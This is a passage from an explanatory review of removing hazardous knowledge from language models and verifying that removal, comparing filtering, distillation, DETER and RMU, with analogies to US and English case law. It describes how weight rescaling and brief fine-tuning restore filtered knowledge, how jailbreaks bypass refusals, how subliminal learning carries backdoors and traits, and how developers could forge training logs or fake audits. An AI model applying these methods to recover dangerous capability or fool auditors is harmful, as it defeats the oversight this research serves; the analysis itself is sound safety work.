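$$q^2 + k^2$$

If both weights are 1, this sum is 2. If *q* is 8 and *k* is one-eighth, the product is still 1 but the sum is about 64, so the same training step changes the product 32 times as much. The effect is less exact in a full model, but anyone who downloads the weights can rescale them in a single pass, without extra data or training.

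Rosati and colleagues tried this on O'Brien's strongly filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart. They set aside 100 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and trained the models on the rest for 293 updates. The scale in the table is the number by which they multiplied the query weights and divided the key weights.

| Model | Scale | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on the other 100 | Updates to first reach 60% in training (median) |
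|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Without rescaling, the filtered model ended training about ten points below the unfiltered model on the training questions. Rescaling closed that gap. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it slower to train than the filtered one, even though it had lost none of its knowledge.

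Rosati and colleagues go beyond their data when they write that O'Brien's results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the way the weights happen to represent the model. Elsewhere they limit the claim to the runs and budget they tested. They ran each condition three times, changing only the order of the questions. They used plain gradient descent with one fixed step size, and they note that other training methods would need a separate analysis. O'Brien and colleagues ran 34 times as many updates and used 16 long passages from scientific papers in each, while Rosati and colleagues used four questions.

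Another weakness is that Rosati and colleagues trained on WMDP's own questions, including those that a model can answer from the options alone, so some of the improvement may have come from better test technique rather than knowledge of biology. On the 100 new questions, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind its twin. With so few questions, that difference could be due to chance or to a real advantage of filtering that survived.

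Rathi and Radford's experiment is some evidence that filtering has a real advantage. They gave each model the step size that restored it fastest, and the filtered models still took longer than the RMU one. This does not settle the matter, because a single step size for the whole model cannot do everything that rescaling does. The most useful next experiment would be to repeat O'Brien's full training run on rescaled models.

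Slow learning under one method of attack does not prove that a model is hard to teach, because an attacker can choose a faster method. The result for the slowed-down unfiltered model is just as troubling, because a developer could use the same trick to make a model look resistant without removing anything.

### What non-exposure proves

A clean room establishes only what its builders had seen, so a court would not need to ask how quickly Phoenix's programmers could have learned IBM's code from the manual. With a hazardous capability, how quickly a model can learn it often matters more than what the model saw in training, because an attacker who downloads the model may try to teach it that capability.

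A developer who records what the filter removed, and honestly estimates what it missed, can show that particular documents contributed little or nothing to a model. This evidence doesn't show how hard it would be to teach the model the filtered material, which the developer can find out only by trying.

The value of filtering depends heavily on who else has the missing material. Viral protein sequences are in public databases, so leaving them out of a 3-billion-weight model's training data creates an obstacle that an attacker can overcome for less than $80. If only a few laboratories hold the material, an attacker has to obtain it before training a model on it. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to dangerous data as well as filtering it. Adding suppression during pretraining, as in *DETER*, may also make it harder to teach the model the missing material.

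## Removing what a model has already learned

A developer who discovers a hazardous capability in a finished model is too late to filter the training data and has to decide how much of the model to rebuild. The most thorough option is to discard the model and train another without the hazardous material. The least thorough is to leave all the knowledge in place and try to stop users from reaching it.

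### Retraining from the beginning

A model retrained on filtered data has the same strengths and weaknesses as any other filtered model, and any hazardous documents that the filter missed will still influence it. Retraining costs about as much as the first training run, plus the cost of labelling the data.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer can prepare for removal during training. The method, SGTM, reserves a small part of the model for the hazardous subject. Training on documents labelled hazardous changes only the reserved weights. For some harmless documents, the training program temporarily sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled documents train the whole model as usual. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Hazardous documents that the labelling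 missed still changed mainly the reserved weights, so SGTM tolerates labelling errors better than a filter does.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and used SGTM to remove its knowledge of biology. SGTM slowed learning of other subjects by 6%. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 85 million for a model whose training data had been filtered to exclude biology articles and 13 million for one that had undergone RMU, an unlearning method described below. SGTM was therefore about as durable as filtering, at least in a small model. But the developer has to choose the subject before training starts, so SGTM cannot be used on a model that already exists.

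### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher. At each position in a text, the teacher gives a probability $p_T(v)$ to every token $v$ that could come next. The student's loss measures how far its own probabilities, $p_S(v)$, are from the teacher's:

$$L = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

The loss is zero only when the two models match on every token. Many developers already distill their models into cheaper versions, so an unlearning step beforehand would add little to their costs.

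Lee and colleagues found that a bilingual model trained to imitate an English-only one could still relearn Korean quickly, but a student that started from random weights could not. A developer with a hazardous model usually has no model that was never exposed to the hazardous knowledge to use as a teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with ordinary unlearning methods, using labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the training data, and then distilled the result into a student with random weights.

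The researchers tested the students by training them on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, at ten different step sizes. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on the language. A second experiment, which removed multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, gave similar results.

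The student's quality depends on the teacher's. In the arithmetic experiment, the MaxEnt method, which trains a model to spread its guesses evenly over all tokens, produced a teacher that answered 80% of addition and subtraction questions correctly and 1.3% of the others. The teacher produced by RMU scored 62% and 6.8%, and distilling it gave less protection. *DUET* (2026) reports a worse case, in which unlearning badly damaged the teacher, and the student lost much of its general knowledge without properly forgetting the target.

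Each student trained for as many steps as the original model, so compared with retraining, this method saves labelling but not much computation. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a cheaper version, UNDO, in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the teacher to discard. The student starts as an exact copy of the teacher when α is 0, and from random weights when α and β are both 1. Raising α made the lost ability harder to restore but lengthened the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computation.

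The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model from Google, with α at 0.25 and no noise. Knowledge of dangerous biology and cybersecurity, as measured by WMDP, returned more slowly. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, was 4.88% lower, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled for too short a time, on only 0.015% as much text as the model's pretraining. That is plausible, but the best evidence for the method is still its results on Korean and arithmetic.

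### The student as a clean team

A student with random weights is like the clean team that builds a program from a specification. The teacher is like the people who studied the original, and its probabilities are like the specification they wrote. Unlearning is like the lawyer's removal of protected material. The developer has an advantage over a company like Phoenix, because random weights certainly contain no knowledge of the original, while a programmer who says she has never read the manual may be mistaken or lying.

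However, the students in this experiment did process the forbidden documents, because Lee and colleagues distilled on the original training text, including the Korean half. The students learned little Korean because they imitated the teacher's useless predictions about that text. A clean-room builder who had read IBM's manual would be disqualified, regardless of what he had learned from it. A developer could leave the hazardous documents out of the distillation, but would first have to find them, and distillation is attractive largely because it avoids that work.

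A lawyer also can't review this specification for signs of what the teacher was supposed to have forgotten, because it consists of probabilities for every token at every position in a vast amount of text.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that this is a real danger. They gave a teacher a preference for an animal, such as owls, and had it write number sequences. They then filtered out any reference to the animal and trained a student on the rest. The student acquired the preference too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that later work found some simple capabilities can also pass to a student this way, as can backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. The effect can survive even a faithful paraphrase of the data, as *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026)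 notes, so a reviewer who checked only the meaning of the text could miss it.

In the original experiments, traits passed from teacher to student only when both came from the same base model. According to the summary in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), Cloud and colleagues also proved that, in this case, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

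A simplified version shows why. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and the teacher's then change by a small amount Δ. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs have shifted by about JΔ. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. Multiplying the two models' changes together, weight by weight, and adding up the results gives

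$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the subject of the training data. This argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because its J is then different.

This suggested a simple remedy of using a student from another base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that this does not always work. They repeated the number experiment with small open-weight models and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

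| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Using a different base model clearly helps prevent transfer when the student learns from the teacher's text. It made no consistent difference when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities, as in Lee and colleagues' work. In that setting, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this transfer happened because the teacher gives a probability to the word "bear" even where the text doesn't mention bears. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply,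 and it almost disappeared between two models of different sizes.

A developer should therefore avoid starting the student from the teacher's weights or from an earlier version of the teacher. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that developers often start from the teacher because it gives better results. The same concern applies to UNDO at low values of α, where the student keeps most of the teacher's weights. Random weights are probably the safest choice. Tang and colleagues found that models only 2,000 steps into pretraining picked up almost nothing from well-trained teachers, although a student will not stay at that stage for long. The developer could also leave terms specific to the hazardous subject out of the loss, and should test the finished student in any case.

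Most research on subliminal learning concerns preferences for animals, trees or colours. A dangerous technical method contains far more information than a preference does, and Lee's student models, which started from random weights, acquired little of the unwanted ability. Subliminal learning is probably more likely to pass on attitudes, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests, than detailed knowledge.

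### Suppression during pretraining

A developer who is training a new model anyway can use the removed documents. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights on educational web pages, with medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They filtered out the most medical 20% of the text and used the most medical 5% as a forget set. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the forget set.

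Gradient ascent runs training backwards, making each token of a document less probable by minimising

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_F}\big[\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\big]$$

Here D_F is the forget set, and p_θ(x_i | x_<i) is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. The model continues to learn everything else from the ordinary training steps in between.

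Glarou and Jaggi then trained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives results for the largest model size. Losses are relative to the unfiltered model, and higher numbers are worse.

| Method | Tokens needed to restore medicine | Loss on general text | Loss on general exam questions | Loss on biology exam questions |
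|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 |

DETER somewhat reduced the model's performance in biology, mostly because of the filter. It lowered scores on general exam questions as much as RMU did. It required only about 2% more computation.

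Restoring medical knowledge took about 20 times as much text after DETER as after filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size, from about threefold in the smallest models. The comparison is somewhat favorable to DETER, because filtering alone raised the loss on medical papers by only 0.21, while DETER raised it by 8.04. Restoring the knowledge after DETER still took only 2.09 million tokens. At roughly 6,000 tokens per paper, an attacker would need about 350 papers instead of 17, which would be an obstacle mainly if the papers were hard to get.

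As with filtering, the amount of knowledge a model had lost poorly predicted how long it took to restore. On medical exam questions, the RMU model's loss was higher than DETER's (+4.69 compared with +4.09), yet restoring it took about a fourteenth as much text. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once. Their attacker chose the best step size but did not rescale the weights, which Rosati and colleagues had done to speed up learning in filtered models. Rescaling might overcome some of DETER's resistance.

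### Unlearning a finished model

Adjusting a finished model's weights takes far less compute than training a new model. When this fails, it is usually because the removed knowledge comes back after a little further training.

Without ordinary training to balance it, gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit, and it can wreck the model. Adding a retain set helps, but the model may still behave strangely. When Lee and colleagues used this combination on their bilingual model, its loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to more than 30. Assigning equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have given a loss of only 12.5. To do so much worse, the model had to put nearly all the probability on wrong tokens when given Korean text, which a model that had never seen the language would be unlikely to do.

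RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, acts on the model's internal signals instead of its predictions. At a chosen layer, the model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, M_θ(x). RMU adjusts the weights to reduce two quantities:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_F}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_R}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - M_{\text{original}}(x) \rVert^2$$

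D_R is the retain set, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far along u the target lies. The forget loss pulls the signals for hazardous text towards this meaningless target, so the later layers receive no useful information from them. The retain loss keeps the signals for other text where they were in the original model. RMU minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, where α sets the weight given to preserving the rest.

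In an early version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a more meaningful direction. They recorded the model's signals when it was told that it was a novice in a subject such as bioterrorism, subtracted its signals when it was told that it was an expert, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. The biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract the answers from a larger model. Before unlearning, the search succeeded within 50 steps. After unlearning, it had still failed at 2,500 steps. They took this as a sign of resilience, but they tested only one biology question and one cybersecurity question, and the later attack by Łucki and colleagues showed how much a different approach could recover.

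### How the methods compare

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) compared 12 methods for unlearning dangerous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, running each for only 125 steps. RMU and NPO, a gentler relative of gradient ascent, scored 27% and 28% on multiple-choice questions. Fan and colleagues then asked for answers in the model's own words and had another model judge whether each contained the correct answer.

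| Method | How it treats hazardous text | Correct open answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the model unchanged | 70% |
| NPO | Makes the text less probable, in steps that shrink as the model moves away from the original | 2% |
| RMU | Scrambles the internal signals | 16% |
| TAR | Builds on RMU by training against simulated attacks | 0% |
| DPO | Trains the model to prefer a refusal to an answer | 24% |
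| ELM | Trains the model to answer as a novice would | 38% |

The model trained with NPO often failed to give real answers, and it responded to one question by repeating "@nate", so its apparent easy win over RMU is misleading. It scored 46% on MMLU, compared with 60% for RMU, and did much worse at following instructions and solving mathematics problems. Fan and colleagues judged that RMU had the best overall balance between forgetting and usefulness.

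Further training changed the ranking. After 100 steps on the forget set, NPO and similar methods generally kept more of their forgetting than RMU did. After 250 steps on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics, RMU kept more than NPO, as measured by the multiple-choice test. Methods designed to resist attack mostly did better under both kinds of training, but TAR made the model's open answers markedly less useful. A hundred steps is a mild attack compared with the 10,000 that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models.

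Compressing a model can sometimes bring knowledge back without any training. People often compress models by storing their weights less precisely, so that they run on cheaper hardware. In a separate test on forgetting books, compressing the NPO model to four bits per weight raised its score on the forgotten material from 2.1 to 30.3. The same compression did not change NPO's score on dangerous biology, so an evaluator cannot assume that a result for one kind of knowledge holds for another.

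### Refusal training and output filters

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline hazardous requests, and output filters both cost little compared with retraining, but neither removes knowledge from the model. Refusal training typically fails when someone finds a prompt that gets past it (a jailbreak), and filters typically fail when someone disguises the answer. Anyone can also train an open-weight model to stop refusing.

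Some methods that researchers call unlearning, such as DPO, are closer to refusal training. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, a model trained with DPO followed instructions and did mathematics about as well as the original, but it still correctly answered almost a quarter of the open questions about dangerous biology.

Leaving the knowledge in place can be useful when the model stays on its developer's servers. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public an unlearned model and letting approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, use the original. This protects the public only as long as the original stays secure, since anyone who stole its weights would have all the knowledge removed from the public version.

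## Tracing whether evidence or output comes from the forbidden source

After a developer removes hazardous material through filtering or unlearning, the model can often still answer some questions on the subject. The developer may say those answers come from ordinary textbooks. Prosecutors make a similar claim about their evidence when they charge someone the government has forced to testify, and US courts have worked out in detail how prosecutors must prove it. The courts look for taint, the influence of a forbidden source on a person, a piece of evidence or a product.

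A hazardous capability is just as dangerous when it comes from a permitted source, so finding no taint would not make a model safe. But if a developer claims that a model never learned from certain documents, someone has to check where the model's knowledge came from.

### A wholly independent source

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them, but the government can override a refusal by granting immunity. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), witnesses before a federal grand jury in California refused to answer even after receiving immunity, because they wanted a promise that the government would never prosecute them for the offences in question. The government had promised only that it would not use their testimony or anything derived from it.

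Justice Powell, writing for the Supreme Court, held that the narrower promise was enough. The witnesses had objected that nobody could detect every subtle use of their testimony. For example, a prosecutor might learn a name from it and then find the evidence by apparently ordinary means. Powell answered that once a defendant shows he testified under immunity about related matters, the prosecution must prove that its evidence comes from "a legitimate source wholly independent of the compelled testimony". The prosecution may not use the testimony even as a lead, and the defendant does not have to rely on the prosecutors' good faith.

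The aim is to leave both sides in "substantially the same position" as if the witness had stayed silent. The equivalent baseline in unlearning is a model that was never exposed to the data. Courts cannot rerun an investigation without the testimony, so they depend on records and on the burden of proof. The prosecution only has to show that its evidence more likely than not came from an independent source. The test is still strict because it covers every indirect use and puts the burden of proof on the prosecution.

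### Witnesses who had heard the testimony

In 1987 Oliver North, a former White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity about the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the money to rebels in Nicaragua. His testimony aired on national television. The prosecutors shielded themselves from it, but many of their witnesses did not.

The prosecutors argued that their evidence was independent because they had been isolated from North's testimony to Congress. In *United States v. North* (1990), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this argument. If only the prosecutors' exposure mattered, a friendly witness's private lawyer could study the testimony and use it to prepare the witness for trial, causing the defendant the same harm. One crucial witness had changed his own account to Congress after hearing North's.

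The court ordered a hearing to examine each witness's testimony separately, line by line where necessary. It suggested that prosecutors could meet their burden by "canning" testimony, or recording what a witness knows before the witness hears anything forbidden. When the prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, it explained that canning was not required. A trial judge might also find, for instance, that a witness who had seen only a newspaper headline was unaffected. But the judge could not settle the matter by reading documents in private or by telling witnesses to speak only from personal knowledge.

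The judges expected that some witnesses would honestly be unable to say how much the testimony had affected them, and that uncertainty would count against the prosecution. This seems right given the Bjorks' experiment, in which people who had tried to forget a list of names lost track of where they had seen the names.

Chief Judge Wald dissented in *United States v. Oliver L. North* because she thought the requirements were unworkable. She argued that investigators cannot record every line of testimony in advance, because they often learn from one witness what they should have asked another. Congress would have to delay public hearings while they tried. Suspects in national scandals would "line up to testify before Congress" in return for what amounted to freedom from prosecution, and officials could protect a colleague by deliberately watching his testimony.

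Wald proposed a less laborious procedure. The prosecution would first show that it had chosen its witnesses and questions without using the testimony, that it had told grand jury witnesses to answer only from personal knowledge, that the judge had given the same instruction at trial, and that the defence had received all recorded statements. The defence would then have to produce a specific sign of taint, such as a contradiction between a witness's earlier and later accounts. The court would hold a full hearing only if the defence did so, and the prosecution would still bear the final burden of proof at that hearing.

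Her colleagues replied that prosecutors could record the testimony of potentially hostile witnesses before they heard North's, and that instructing a witness doesn't show what influenced him. The second reply is strong, because Wald's five steps mostly concern the prosecutors' behaviour, while the worry was that North's testimony had influenced the witnesses. But she was right that the burden would be hard to meet. The prosecution dropped the case in 1991, after Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser, testified that North's testimony had coloured his own.

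### Separating tainted evidence from the rest

A later case made the test more manageable. On 16 September 2007, guards from the security company Blackwater were involved in a shooting at Nisur Square in Baghdad that killed 14 Iraqi civilians and wounded 20. Within two days, all 19 guards on the team had given statements to the State Department, which the courts treated as compelled. The press obtained and reported some of these statements, and guards who later testified for the prosecution read the reports. A trial judge dismissed the charges against five guards because the compelled statements had tainted the evidence.

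In *United States v. Slough*, Senior Circuit Judge Williams (2011) reversed that decision for four of the defendants (the government had already asked to drop the charges against the fifth). The trial judge had discarded each witness's testimony as a whole, even though some of it described things that appeared in neither the defendants' statements nor the news. Witnesses could not have learned those details from the news reports, although reading the reports might have prompted a witness to come forward.

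Other parts had two possible sources. The articles repeated claims from the guards' statements, but they also quoted Blackwater's representatives, who had said much the same. Williams held that a tainted source does not establish taint when a clean one could have had the same effect, and that the court must ask whether the evidence would have existed anyway. The trial judge had excluded one guard's journal because the news reports were "a cause" of his writing it. Under Williams's test, the journal was admissible if the guard would probably have written it without the defendants' statements. The court also had to assess taint separately for each defendant.

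The court removed long passages from the published opinion because they might have spread the taint. The prosecution survived, unlike North's, and in 2014 a jury convicted Paul Slough and two of the others of manslaughter. President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

An evaluator could sort test questions in the same way. Suppose a developer claims to have removed 40 restricted papers from a model's training data. Questions that open textbooks also answer would reveal little about whether this is true. The evaluator would learn far more from questions whose answers appear only in the papers and that the model could not work out. If the model gets many of those right, the developer would need to explain where the answers came from.

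### Copying without knowing it

In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff usually has to prove copying but rarely needs direct proof. A court may infer copying if the defendant had access to the original and produced something very similar. The defendant's sincere belief that they did not copy is then no defence.

George Harrison lost *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976) even though the judge accepted that he had not copied "He's So Fine" deliberately. He lost because he had clearly had access to the song, which had topped the American chart in 1963, and the melody of his own song was nearly identical.

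English judges reached a similar result for confidential information in *Seager v. Copydex* (1967). Seager, an inventor, discussed one carpet grip with the company Copydex and also told its staff about his idea for another. After the talks failed, Copydex produced a grip very like the second one, under a name Seager had suggested. The Court of Appeal accepted that the staff sincerely believed the idea was their own, but it thought the coincidences were too strong to be explained by anything except unconscious use. It held Copydex liable to pay for the information.

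A model's description of where its knowledge came from should count for even less than Harrison's, since the model has no record of which documents changed its weights. An evaluator can infer exposure from close similarity, just as these courts did. If the model reproduces a restricted paper's unusual mistake, for example, independent discovery is unlikely. A lack of similarity is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't exposed, because a model can use a method without repeating anyone's words.

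### Recording a model before exposure

The nearest technical equivalent of canned testimony is a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that a developer saves partway through training. If the developer trains on a hazardous collection only after saving a checkpoint, an evaluator can test the model from before and after that training. A checkpoint has one advantage over a witness's recorded statement, which is that the evaluator can ask it new questions. That answers part of Wald's objection that investigators do not know in advance what they will need to ask.

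Developers usually mix their training data, so there may be no checkpoint from before the model saw the forbidden material. Even if there is one, not every later improvement comes from that material. Suppose that such a checkpoint scores 30% on a test, and the finished model, after exposure and unlearning, scores 41%. A baseline model that never saw the forbidden material but received all the same permitted training scores 38%. The permitted data can then account for eight of the eleven percentage points, and the other three may come from the forbidden material or from chance. An evaluator who had only the checkpoint might attribute all eleven to the forbidden material.

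The developer should also keep a training log showing which documents the model processed at each step. Like the dated records of a clean room, the log is more convincing if the developer could not have changed it later without being detected. For example, the developer can give an outsider a cryptographic fingerprint of each part of the log during training. Any later change to the log would produce a different fingerprint.

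### Why the weights cannot prove where they came from

A developer might hope to skip the records and let an auditor examine the finished weights. Thudi and colleagues explain why this fails. Training usually processes a small batch of examples at a time and moves the weights by the average of their gradients:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla L(\theta_t, x_i)$$

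Here b is the number of examples in the batch and x_i is one of them. Only the average gradient affects the weights. In a model with a single weight, two examples with gradients of 1 and 3 have the same effect as two examples with gradients of 2 each, so nobody can tell from the resulting weight which pair the developer used.

Thudi and colleagues compare this to a castle built from borrowed Lego blocks. If one friend wants a block back and another has lent an identical one, the builder can return the spare without changing the castle. A dishonest builder could paint a spare block to match, much as a developer could enter a substitute batch in the training log.

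Researchers had earlier proposed training logs as a defence against people who steal a finished model and claim to have trained it. A thief would have to invent an entire plausible history, but a developer who wants to fake unlearning already has the real one and needs to alter only the steps that used the forbidden examples. Thudi and colleagues therefore suggest methods that can prove a computer carried out the unlearning procedure.

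Forging a log may be harder in practice than their argument implies. Matching the change in one weight is easy, but a convincing substitute has to match the change in every weight at once. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forgeries left errors often several orders of magnitude larger than the differences from honestly repeating a training step. An auditor who knew the normal size of those differences could spot the forgery.

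*The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds a mathematical limit. Under its assumptions, the size of the set of data that would work as a forgery is at most

$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where ε is the permitted error, d is the number of dimensions in the data, and r is a smaller number that depends on how the model responds to changes in the data. If ε is 0.01 and d exceeds r by 20, the limit is 10⁻²⁰. Data chosen at random would almost never work. This is less comforting than it sounds, because a dishonest developer would search for suitable data instead of choosing at random.

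*zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the data. The scheme includes defences against two kinds of forgery, in which the developer either manipulates the supposedly random choice of batches or replaces a deleted example with the most similar one from the same category. However, the proof would cover only the data that the developer declared. If a paraphrase of a restricted paper remained among the permitted documents, the proof could be valid even though the model had learned the paper's contents.

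### Why membership inference is weak evidence

An outsider without the log may try membership inference, which usually means checking whether the model predicts a document unusually well, as a sign that it was in the training data. This works poorly for large language models. One document among trillions of tokens may leave hardly any trace, and the model may predict a document well because the training data included quotations from it or similar texts. An evaluator also needs comparable documents that were certainly not in the training data, and these are hard to find when nobody outside the company knows what the model was trained on.

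Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, showed how much the comparison matters. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on 1,000 documents and treated 200 of them as the forget set. For reference, they repeated the fine-tuning with only the other 800. They then used AUC to measure how well a membership score separated the 200 documents from a comparison group. AUC is the probability that the score ranks a random document from one group above a random document from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value far from 0.5 in either direction means the score separates the groups.

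The retrained models should have scored about 0.5, since their fine-tuning had left out the 200 documents. Both scored 0.47 on abstracts of scientific papers. They scored 0.12 and 0.26 on extracts from books, so the test wrongly indicated that they still contained traces of the forget set. The comparison books came from a different population than the forget set. When Gulati and Wunder retested one model using unused books from the same pool as the forget set, its score rose from 0.26 to 0.52. They made this change only after seeing the problem, but the result is a good reason to test any membership measure on a retrained model before trusting it.

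It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a chance-level AUC as proof of selective forgetting. Gulati and Wunder tried gradient ascent on the forget set, balanced by ordinary training on the retain set, at seven strengths. At four of them, the average AUC was close enough to 0.5 to count as chance. But these models also had at least twelve times their earlier perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on the retained documents. They had become bad at predicting text in general rather than selectively forgetting the forget set.

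### Six questions in one verdict

Gulati and Wunder argue that an auditor must keep six questions apart.

| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Current membership | Can a test distinguish the removed documents from comparable ones that the model never saw in fine-tuning? |
| Deletion history | Does a comparison of the model before and after unlearning reveal which documents the developer removed? |
| Targeted shift | Did predictions of the removed documents change as they would after retraining, without a similar change for the retained ones? |
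| Usefulness | Does the model still predict retained and new documents well? |
| Detector capability | How reliably does the test identify removed documents at a given error rate? |
| Detector access | Does the test need only the model's outputs, both versions of the model, or the weights as well? |

A developer's report can easily answer one of these questions while appearing to answer another. With deletion history, for example, someone who has the versions of a model from before and after deletion may be able to identify the removed documents, even when the new version alone doesn't reveal them. That would help an authorised auditor, but also an employee who wanted to find out whose data the company had deleted.

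To pass the audit, a single model had to score close to chance on membership, move at least halfway towards the retrained model on the forget set, move no more than a fifth as far on the retain set, and raise perplexity by no more than 10%. On the scientific abstracts, the retrained Llama model passed in all three runs, while three unlearning methods that use less compute than retraining failed at every tested setting. Further training on 200 new documents, with nothing deleted, moved predictions on the forget set 13% of the way towards the retrained model, so an auditor cannot treat every small change as forgetting.

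Even a very good detector can mislead when deletions are rare. If a fraction π of the documents are deleted ones, and the test flags a fraction t of those and a fraction f of the others, then the share of flagged documents that really are deleted is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose the test flags 98% of deleted documents and 1% of the others. With one deleted document for every 100 others, precision is 0.98 / (0.98 + 1), or about 49%, so about half of the flags would be false. Gulati and Wunder's two best detectors had AUCs above 0.99, but their projected precision at this ratio was between 37% and 79%.

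These results come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and only from documents added in fine-tuning, so they do not show that the three methods always fail. The procedure also requires retraining at least a few reference models, which would be very expensive for material spread through a large model's original training data.

### Disproving a claim of unlearning

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* proposes testing the unlearning procedure rather than a single finished model. The auditor randomly chooses which of several batches of data to include in training, has the developer's procedure unlearn them, and then tries to guess from the finished model which batches were included. If unlearning worked, the guesses should be about as accurate as coin tosses.

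The simplest version has two batches, of which the auditor includes one. Suppose that the procedure promises approximate unlearning with some ε, and that δ is zero. Either choice must then produce a range of models within ε of the retrained one, so the two ranges are within 2ε of each other. This limits the probability p of a correct guess:

$$p \le \frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{1+e^{2\varepsilon}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

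If the auditor is right 90% of the time over many runs, ε must be at least about 1.1, so a developer who promised 0.1 has broken that promise. The full method also corrects for lucky guesses. It uses more batches, which lets it detect much larger violations.

On image data and Shakespeare's text, the audit found only very small lower bounds on ε for methods with a mathematical guarantee. For methods without one, including gradient ascent and further training on the retain set, the bounds were often above 50 or 60. At 50, the multiplier in the guarantee is about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. The audit can only disprove a claim, since a low bound may just mean that the auditor guessed badly. It also requires training and unlearning many times, which limits it to small models for now.

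### Passing an audit without forgetting

A developer who controls a model's outputs can fake them. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built two such fakes for image classifiers. One retrained only the last part of the model, which turns its internal representations into an answer. The other left the model unchanged, but detected the images an auditor would ask about and returned the kind of answer a model gives for images it was not trained on. Three tests that used only outputs accepted the fakes about 97% of the time.

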